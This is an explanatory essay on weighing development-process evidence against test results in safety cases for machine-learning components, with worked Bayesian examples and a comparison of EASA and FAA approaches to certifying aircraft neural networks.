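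Safety arguments can combine process evidence with test results at assurance claim points, which mark where a reader could reasonably ask for more support. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* gives the example of an argument that engineers have dealt with every hazard, which needs a claim point where they explain why they believe they found them all. ISO also uses claim points for cars, and its August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes examples for an assumption, a step of reasoning and an item of evidence.

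Hawkins, Richardson and Kelly, in *Using Process Models in System Assurance*, complain that assurance cases tend to discuss confidence in very general terms, and propose a pattern for making it specific. To show that a test result is trustworthy, the developer argues separately that the people and tools, the inputs, the techniques, the outputs and any smaller activities were good enough. How good each must be depends on its role. For example, if someone independently reviews every file a tool produces, the argument needs less evidence about the tool.

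### Patterns for trained components

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, applies these ideas to trained components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with an argument pattern, a diagram of claims with blanks for project details.

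The top claim is that the component satisfies its safety requirements in a defined environment. To support it, the developer has to show that the model's requirements are a valid translation of the component's, and that the model meets them. Verification results support the claim that the model meets its requirements, but, as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) explains, developers still need to provide assurance about how they made the model. The patterns for data and learning join the argument at claim points.

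In the data pattern, the developer argues that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the learning pattern, the developer uses the development log to justify the type of model, its parameters and the way the team trained it. The verification pattern includes a claim that the people who verified the model worked independently of those who developed it.

A pattern makes it harder to forget one of these claims, but a developer can still fill it in badly. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous. They also want the verification data to over-represent difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog. This is a good way to find faults, but anyone using the resulting error rate in a calculation must first adjust it for the extra difficult cases.

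#### Categories of evidence in the car standard

The ISO standard's guidance on structuring an assurance argument includes categories of evidence, and a separate clause covers how to combine numerical targets with qualitative arguments. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) proposed four categories while the committee was drafting the standard. The right-hand column applies them to the traffic-sign camera.

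| Burton's category | For the camera |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | 12 errors in 10,000 images |
| Evaluation of the model's weaknesses | Whether errors come in runs, and how much haze the model tolerates |
| Measures during operation | The share of wrong speed limits that a check against the map catches |
| Measures during design | Rules for choosing training images; reasons for the type of model |

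Burton doesn't expect any single category of evidence to be enough. Inferring the failure rate on the road from the rate measured on a sample takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which the other categories are meant to reduce. For example, software can filter out a single wrong frame more easily than ten in a row.

Most process evidence belongs in the last category, and Burton wants developers to validate their design measures using evidence from the first two. Adding 2,000 snowy images to the training set may reduce errors in snow, but the team still has to measure whether it does. This is close to Habli and Kelly's view, but Burton also demands that a good practice produce a visible improvement.

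Safety cases for general-purpose AI seem to focus even more on the product. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sort evidence into seven families: empirical, mechanistic, comparative, expert-driven, formal, operational and model-based. None is specifically about how the developer worked. But Lee and colleagues also note that an outside company may update the model an application runs on, and that the application's owner doesn't control these updates. An owner who relies on earlier tests therefore needs a record showing whether the model has changed since.

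### A small argument for a stop-sign detector

In the BSI example, Hawkins requires the component to detect stop signs in 95% of frames when they are within 80 metres. Suppose the team tests it on 1,000 frames, each showing a different sign, and it detects 966. Allowing for luck, this supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the true detection rate is at least about 95.5%. The argument from that score to the requirement has several steps, each with its own possible weakness:

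| Step in the safety argument | What could be wrong | Evidence that answers the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model detected 966 of 1,000 signs | The scoring program may miscount | Runs of the program on images with known answers |
| The labels are right | Labellers may have drawn boxes wrongly | Independent labels for a random sample |
| The signs were new to the model | Some may also appear in the training images | The location and drive of every image |
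| The frames are typical of British roads | Winter or country roads may be missing | The data requirements, and the competence of whoever judged the coverage |
| The vehicle runs the model that the team tested | Someone may have released another version | The hash in the release record |

Suppose an auditor compares locations and finds that 200 of the 1,000 signs also appear in the training images. The model detected all 200. Without them, its score is 766 out of 800, or 95.75%, which still looks like a pass. But the smaller sample supports a claim of only about 94.4%, so the team can no longer show that the component meets the requirement, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

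However, if the model had detected only 930 of 1,000 new signs, it would have failed even with perfect records. Better evidence about the labelling would only have increased confidence that it had failed.

The table also helps by making the team look for reasons why it might be wrong. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) lists confirmation bias, after-the-fact assurance and paperwork for its own sake among the weaknesses of current practice, which recalls the Nimrod's safety case. In argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) have developers write down "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite, such as a test in which the detector misses far too many signs. An undercutting defeater only removes support for the claim. The 200 repeated signs are an undercutting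 defeater, since they don't show that the detector is bad.

### Putting a number on a good process

An example gives a rough idea of how much process evidence matters. Suppose a component fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour if its developers made it well and 10⁻⁴ per hour if they made it badly, and that it then runs for 10,000 hours without failing.

A badly made component would pass this test with probability exp(−10⁻⁴ × 10,000) = exp(−1), or 36.8%, and a well-made one with probability exp(−0.001), or 99.9%. To find the probability that a component that passed is badly made, the assessor uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting probability of each kind of component by its chance of passing and then dividing the result for badly made components by the sum of the two.

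| | Start at 50% badly made | Start at 10% badly made |
|---|---|---|
| Badly made and no failures | 0.5 × 0.368 = 0.184 | 0.1 × 0.368 = 0.037 |
| Well made and no failures | 0.5 × 0.999 = 0.4995 | 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.899 |
| Chance that it is badly made after the test | 0.184 / 0.683 = 27% | 0.037 / 0.936 = 3.9% |

If good process evidence justified starting at 10% instead of 50%, it would replace about 22,000 hours of clean testing in this example. Someone who started at 50% would need about 32,000 clean hours to get down to 3.9%, compared with about 10,000 for someone who started at 10%.

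But the process evidence has to be strong to do that. To lower the probability from 50% to 10%, a well-made component must be nine times as likely as a badly made one to have the records the assessor saw. Suppose 90% of well-made components have tidy records, but so do 45% of badly made ones. Tidy records then lower the starting probability only to 33%, and the test reduces it to 16%. Evidence that almost any company could produce therefore makes little difference, however much of it there is.

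Even with only a 3.9% chance that the component is badly made, its expected failure rate is about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 40 times the rate for a well-made component. Nearly all of that expected rate comes from the small chance that it is badly made.

The assessor must also avoid counting the test twice. An auditor who knows that a component has just run for 10,000 test hours without failure may forgive gaps in its records. If the assessor then bases the starting probability on that audit and adds the test results afterwards, the same hours raise confidence twice. It is safer to set the starting probability before anyone sees the test results.

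### How much depends on honest reports

The calculation so far assumes that the test took place as the developer reported. Suppose 10% of components are unsafe, and a test catches 95% of those and passes every safe one. Of 10,000 components, 50 of the 1,000 unsafe ones pass, along with all 9,000 safe ones. If developers report honestly, 50 of the 9,050 reported passes, or 0.55%, are unsafe.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer reports a pass regardless of the result. Of the 1,000 unsafe components, 100 are reported as passing for this reason. The test misses 5% of the other 900, which adds 45. The unsafe share of reported passes rises to 145 out of 9,145, or 1.6%. The table compares two ways of lowering this share.

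| | Unsafe components reported as passing | Unsafe share of reported passes |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports | 50 | 0.55% |
| 10% chance of a pass regardless | 145 | 1.6% |
| The same, but the test catches 99.9% | About 101 | 1.1% |
| The original test, but a 1% chance of a pass regardless | About 60 | 0.66% |

The better test misses one-fiftieth as many unsafe components, but it helps less than an audit that reduces the chance of false reporting from 10% to 1%, because no test can catch an unsafe component if the developer ignores the result.

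The 10% figure also assumes that developers of safe and unsafe components are equally tempted to cheat. But a developer whose component passes has no reason to cheat. At Daihatsu, staff cheated because they felt they couldn't let a test fail. If developers of unsafe components report a pass regardless of the result 30% of the time, the unsafe share rises to 3.6%. Evidence about a developer's past conduct and about pressure from management therefore affects how much a test report can be trusted, even when the test is excellent.

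### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

A real component could have any failure rate, not just one of two. If the target is 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, a component might fail ten times too often, at 10⁻⁶, and still have a 99% chance of running for 10,000 hours without failure. To account for every possible rate, an assessor would have to say before the test how likely each one is, and few people could justify such detailed beliefs.

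Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from the assessor. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor commits to one modest statement, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no more than 10⁻⁷". Many sets of more detailed beliefs fit that statement. The method finds the set that leaves the least confidence after the test, and the assessor claims only that level of confidence.

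For a test without failures, the worst case is fairly easy to find. Call the starting confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε, the limit the assessor wants to demonstrate *p* and the length of the test T. The most pessimistic way to distribute the confidence θ is to put all of it exactly at ε, because any better component would be more likely to pass. The most pessimistic place for the remaining doubt is just above *p*, because a component that is only slightly too bad has the best chance of getting through. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least

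θ exp(−εT) / [θ exp(−εT) + (1 − θ) exp(−*p*T)]

With 90% starting confidence in a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 failure-free hours, this method gives 96.1% confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁴. The calculation is the same one that gave 3.9% before, but the claim is a thousand times weaker because the method no longer assumes that every component is either badly made or very good. For a limit of 10⁻⁶, confidence rises only from 90% to 90.1%, so the test adds almost nothing. Reaching 95% would take about 830,000 hours, which is still much less than the 3 million hours that testing alone would need.

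#### Driverless cars

Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied a version of this method to driverless cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Earlier calculations, such as the one behind Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles without a death, left out anything the developer knew before the cars went on the road. Zhao and colleagues argue that this knowledge could help substantially if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety.

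Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. By the formula, the car must then drive about 76 million miles without a death for the assessor to be 95% confident that it is no worse than the human rate. With a starting confidence of only 50%, the distance rises to about 300 million miles, which is more than Kalra and Paddock's figure. The two methods measure slightly different things, since a conventional confidence level isn't the probability that the car is safe.

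A death changes the worst case, because a sceptic could then suppose that a good car would have a death rate of almost zero, which would make a single death nearly conclusive evidence that the car isn't good. Zhao and colleagues prevent this by also having the assessor state a rate that no car could beat. This is reasonable on public roads, where even a perfect driver may be hit by somebody else.

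The method keeps an assessor from relying on detail they can't justify, but it can't correct the 90% figure if it is wrong. Like a plain count of miles, it also assumes that future driving will be similar to past driving and that the car will stay the same.

### When two lines of evidence share a weakness

Developers often present process evidence and test results as independent reasons to trust a component. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments…* (2007), Littlewood and Wright examined how much a second line of evidence adds, using a model of a safety system supported by statistical testing and program verification. In one fairly plausible example, adding verification reduced the doubt to a third of what remained after testing alone. That gain is useful, but smaller than it would be if the two were independent and their chances of error could be multiplied.

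Process evidence and test results can both miss the same mistake, even when the auditor and the tester do their work properly. The faulty instruction to draw boxes around only the visible part of a stop sign is an example. The auditor compares the labels with the instruction and finds that they agree. The tester then compares the model's boxes with those labels and finds that they agree too.

Suppose again that 10% of components are unsafe, and that an audit and a test each miss 10% of those. A component that passes one check has about a 1.1% chance of being unsafe. If the two checks fail independently, passing both reduces that chance to 0.11%. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared flaw, such as a wrong instruction, both miss about 5.3% of unsafe components, and the second pass only roughly halves the chance, to about 0.58%.

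More checks based on the same instructions would have the same limit. The camera maker would do better to have another firm label some test images according to the original safety requirement, without seeing the instructions.

Littlewood and Wright also found that an entirely favourable second line of evidence can reduce confidence. Suppose the best models for reading signs get about one in 1,000 wrong, and there is a 1% chance that the scoring program is broken and marks every answer correct. A working program would have only about a 0.005% chance of recording no errors in 10,000 images. So if the report shows no errors, there is about a 99.6% chance that the program is broken. The camera's 12 errors are therefore more reassuring than a perfect score would have been. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether such reversals happen when experts judge real systems.

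### Whether to trust the numbers

All these methods need a starting probability. This should ideally come from records of many similar components, showing how often those with good process evidence later turned out to be badly made. Such records barely exist, and studies of process and defects don't supply them. An assessor who starts at 10% is therefore relying mostly on expert judgement, and another expert might start at 30%.

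Large arguments make this worse because they contain many judgements. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) estimates the work of assessing an argument with about 350 claims and items of evidence, 132 of them evidence. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident in each item of evidence, and the conclusion needs all of them. If the items are independent, confidence in the conclusion is 0.99¹³², or about 27%. If their weaknesses always coincide, it is 99%. In the worst case, where the weaknesses overlap as little as possible, it could be zero. The result depends almost entirely on how the items are related, which is usually what the assessor knows least about.

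Graydon and Holloway reviewed proposed methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that they can produce implausible results. They also found that proponents usually supported their methods with an example that gave a plausible answer, rather than an experiment or a study of past systems. Diemert and Weber quote Graydon and Holloway's complaint that the papers contained "no empirical evidence of scalability", and try to provide some. With sensible default settings, they estimate that a method based on Bayesian networks takes 14 hours of work, and one that records both a verdict and how firmly the assessor holds it takes 26. They estimate 13 hours for Certus, their own method, which lets assessors use words such as "high".

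These estimates are useful for comparing the methods but of little use for predicting how long a careful assessment takes. Diemert and Weber assume five minutes for each judgement about evidence, and these judgements take up 11 of the 13 hours estimated for Certus. Five minutes is enough to check that someone approved a document, but hardly enough to decide whether 1,000 images represent British roads. If an assessor spent an hour on each of the 132 items instead, the assessment would take about 134 hours.

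Bloomfield and colleagues call the "calculus of confidence" a research topic, and expect that in many cases people will instead judge whether they have dealt with each doubt well enough. For frontier AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that developers often state their main claim, such as that deploying a system poses no unacceptable risk, as simply true or false, though they often can't be that certain. Stating that the claim is true therefore hides doubt, but a figure such as 96.1% can suggest more precision than anyone has.

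An assessor who doesn't know the exact starting probability can instead calculate the highest one that would still allow the component to be accepted. Suppose a regulator will accept the component if, after 10,000 clean hours, the chance that it is badly made is at most 5%. In the two-rate example, the starting probability then has to be 12.5% or less. The assessor therefore only has to decide whether the evidence about the developers and their work justifies odds of at least seven to one that they made the component well. If it doesn't, the formula also gives the amount of testing needed. An assessor who would go no lower than 30%, for example, needs about 21,000 clean hours in total to reach the same 5%.

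## How aviation regulators weigh the two for neural networks

An assessor can weigh process evidence against test results for each component, but an aviation regulator has to decide much of this in advance, because a manufacturer can't supply training records that nobody told it to keep. The regulator can require evidence that the manufacturer trained a neural network properly, or it can accept thorough verification of the finished network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for two helicopter makers and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace, compare the European and American approaches. EASA began by writing general objectives for learned components, whereas the FAA began with individual projects and plans to generalise from them.

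### EASA's W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the needs of the aircraft to the requirements for each part, the bottom is where the part is built, and the right side runs up through tests of the part and then of the system around it. In a 2020 project, EASA and Daedalean, a company that develops neural networks for aircraft, adapted the V into a W-shaped process for machine learning.

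For a network that reads runway signs, the first V covers setting the network's requirements, collecting images, training the network, and then testing it. The second V covers converting the trained network to run on the aircraft's computer and testing it again, first on its own and then as part of the whole system.

EASA includes the training in its assessment because, as it explains in a September 2026 paper, a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". But EASA doesn't accept good training as a substitute for verification. The developer must also put a numerical limit on how much worse the network could do on new inputs than on the data it learned from. If the network misreads 0.1% of the signs in its training data, and the limit is another 0.1 percentage points, the developer is claiming that it will misread at most 0.2% of new signs.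 Developers usually support this claim with both mathematical analysis and tests on varied, difficult data.

The developer must also identify the hardware and software it used for training. It has to qualify them only if it claims certification credit for them, which means using their reliability as evidence for approval. For example, a company would have to qualify its training software if it wanted to skip some tests on each retrained network because the software had always produced good networks. It wouldn't have to if it fully verified each finished network, and EASA's rule for other tools is similar. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA prefers developers to rely on the training environment as little as possible.

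EASA will initially accept only components below the two highest design assurance levels, A and B. It also accepts only offline supervised learning, in which developers train the network on labelled examples before release and its weights then stay fixed. The developer can't argue for a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. Excluding levels A and B suggests that EASA doesn't yet think a well-documented training process and good test results are enough where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

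#### From guidance to rules

EASA's objectives come from its concept papers, which are guidance. It can already apply them to individual projects through special conditions, so for now it also decides case by case. However, it starts from a published list of objectives.

EASA took the first step towards general rules on 10 November 2025, when it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), it covers data-driven AI and allows controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. The proposal is a generic framework, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial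 Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. However, EASA's September account of its recent work lists only the first proposal.

In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 AI, systems that may operate with the human user far away or absent. These AI levels describe how much the human does and are independent of design assurance levels. For example, an advisory system that a pilot can ignore is at AI Level 1 whatever its design assurance level.

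Reinforcement learning will probably make process evidence harder to judge, because the developer often has no labelled dataset for an auditor to sample. The auditor would have to examine the simulator and the reward function instead.

### The FAA and the cruise-level adviser

American regulations require aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, regardless of how it was made. In its July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA expects these regulations to work for "learned AI", which doesn't change in service. But the FAA has no accepted way to show that a neural network complies, because its software guidance depends on tracing software to detailed requirements, and a network's weights don't trace to any.

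The FAA therefore encourages companies to start with projects where a failure would do little harm. For each project, the FAA and the company negotiate what evidence is needed and record the result in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing guidance doesn't answer. Collins used this route for its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. The function uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computation. Because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice, the function is at level D, the second-lowest.

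Kyle Ford of Collins told a conference panel that the function wasn't a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself", which took over a year of work with the FAA (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*).

Collins submitted a white paper containing:

- the network's design, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, how Collins collected and selected them, and the training procedure, including tools and parameter choices;
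- test results showing that the network met its requirements.

The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could demonstrate compliance, and the FAA approved an issue paper recording the method. It applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for aircraft equipment. As in Europe, the requirements for the network were not relaxed even though it was only part of a larger piece of software.

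The FAA therefore did receive evidence about training. Bezzecchi and colleagues don't report any requirement to qualify the training software. They also don't report what the FAA would have done with excellent test results and poor training records, which would have been the best test of how it weighs the two.

The case also avoided a difficulty that arises one level higher, at level C, where developers must trace low-level requirements to high-level ones. *Runway Sign Classifier* reports a traceability problem with that objective. Cofer (2023), the Collins engineer who co-wrote the comparison, calls such objectives irrelevant to neural networks and thinks it is harder to show that training introduced no unintended behaviour.

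### A joint standard

Both regulators accept the same standard, DO-178C, for ordinary aircraft software, so a manufacturer can do most of the work once. Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been trying to write an equivalent for machine learning, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of committee slides, describes the seventh draft of the standard. Like EASA's guidance, the draft has a W-shaped life cycle and covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service. It applies only up to level C, so a manufacturer can't use it for a function that the hazard analysis puts at level A or B. Its objectives become more demanding as the possible harm increases.

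The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. Many comments on a long technical draft concern wording, so the number doesn't show how deeply the members disagreed. The committee needed a second ballot and missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and a document on use cases should follow by the end of June 2027, so the first companies to apply the standard may not have them.

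EASA's main concern is whether the draft will arrive in time to support the rules that the AI Act requires. The FAA objects that the draft emphasises how developers make a network instead of evaluating the network that goes into the aircraft. The FAA has described six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. The examples below are invented.

| Characteristic | Cruise-level adviser | Runway-sign camera |
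|---|---|---|
| Precision: how closely outputs match the expected ones | Compare its advice with the original algorithm's | Compare its answers with people's labels |
| Behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions | Enter a weight above the aircraft's maximum | Show it an advertising board |
| Expected error in use | Average the error over many planned flights | Measure the error rate on new images |
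| Confidence in the output | Calculate how often the advice is within 500 feet of the best altitude | Calculate how far the true error rate could be from the measured one |
| Sensitivity to small changes | Add 10 kg to the weight | Add a little haze |
| Completeness of the data | Check that the data cover the range of every input | Argue that the images cover every relevant airport, light and weather |

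Most of these are evidence about the product, but checking the last one for a neural network that processes camera images requires the data collection records, so even the FAA's list depends partly on evidence about the development process.

### Few inputs or many

Suppose the adviser takes five inputs, such as weight, temperature and wind, and the team divides the range of each into 100 steps. This gives 100⁵, or 10 billion, combinations. A computer that runs the network a million times a second can try them all in under three hours.

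The existing algorithm that the network replaces also gives the team an unusually good source of correct answers. If it takes a tenth of a second per answer, 1,000 processors could calculate all 10 billion in about 12 days.

The inputs in flight will usually fall between these steps. For a small network, engineers may be able to prove a limit on how quickly the advice can change. If the steps in weight are 500 kg apart, no weight is more than 250 kg from a tested one. If the advice can't change by more than 0.2 feet per kilogram, the advice for an untested weight is within 50 feet of the advice for the nearest tested one. If each of the other four inputs also adds at most 50 feet, the total difference is at most 250 feet.

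A team that had done all this would need very little evidence about training. Even if it had picked the weights at random, the advice would still be as good as the checks showed. The team would still need records proving that the network it checked is the one in the aircraft, and separate evidence that the original algorithm was right, since the network could copy that algorithm's mistakes.

None of this works for camera images. A grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Most are meaningless noise, but nobody can write a rule that picks out the ones a camera might see at an airport, and no older algorithm can supply the right answers. The team has to test a sample, and what the results prove depends on who chose the images, whether the network had already learned from them and whether the labels are correct. Process evidence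 should carry more weight as the share of possible inputs that a developer has to leave untested grows.

The FAA seems to accept part of this argument. Its roadmap proposes an industry standard for validating networks as black boxes, by their inputs and outputs alone, but only for "some learned AI" where that strategy is adequate.

Research funded by the FAA also takes training into account when the network has to interpret images. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for a hypothetical system that uses cameras to keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after landing. The method starts from three properties of the product: its requirements capture what people want from it, it meets those requirements, and nothing else in it can cause unacceptable harm. The researchers also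 consider the data used for training and testing, to connect the network to the dangers for the aircraft.

An earlier version of their argument covered a level D function in simple operating conditions. The camera system is level A, so the possible harm and the range of inputs both increased, and the comparison can't show which increase calls for more process evidence. The work is also research, not FAA policy.

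A manufacturer can sometimes reduce what either kind of evidence has to prove by adding a conventional monitor. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another FAA research report, assesses this approach, called run-time assurance, among other methods. For the cruise-level adviser, a few lines of code could reject any altitude above the aircraft's limit, but a monitor for the runway system would need its own way of finding the centre line. In its roadmap, the FAA also asks why a backup that can guarantee safe performance isn't the main system.

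### Reconciling the two approaches

Before collecting any data, a manufacturer following EASA's approach can see most of what it will have to record. But EASA chose many of its objectives before it had approved a learned component, and there is little evidence about which of them make networks safer. A company with a small network could spend months documenting how it was trained, even though direct checks of the network had made those details almost irrelevant.

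The FAA's approach ties the evidence to a real product and avoids some of that waste. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation*, a statement from American manufacturers, supports a similar approach. It recommends that regulators judge AI by its role in the whole system instead of regulating the model, and that they set the same safety requirements as for conventional systems with the same risk. Those requirements are fair, but the same evidence may not be enough to show that a system meets them, because a reviewer can read conventional code and look for mistakes in a way that nobody can with a network's weights.

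Approving projects one at a time is also slow, and an agreement about a level D adviser gives little guidance to the maker of a level B camera system. The FAA planned to publish position papers in early 2026 that would generalise from several projects, but set no date for its broader advisory circulars. In 2024 it thought that internationally agreed methods for the most critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

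Bezzecchi and colleagues want both regulators to support the joint standard and then formally recognise it. They also suggest that the regulators use the existing safety agreement between the United States and the EU to accept each other's findings, and run joint pilot projects. Until the rules match, they want regulators to publish more detailed guidance for common uses, and manufacturers to build components that meet the stricter requirement on each point. Bezzecchi and colleagues work for employers that would save money if one approval counted everywhere, but duplicate certification does add costs, and these could keep useful safety functions out of aircraft.

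Publishing the standard wouldn't by itself answer the FAA's objection that the standard emphasises process too much. A joint pilot on a level C camera network would probably help more, because both regulators would have to decide what to do about the same gaps in the training records. The committee could also scale the process objectives to how much of the input range a developer can verify directly, as well as to the possible harm. Collins could then meet some of the objectives with its table of checked answers, while the maker of the runway-sign camera would still have to produce its labelling instructions.
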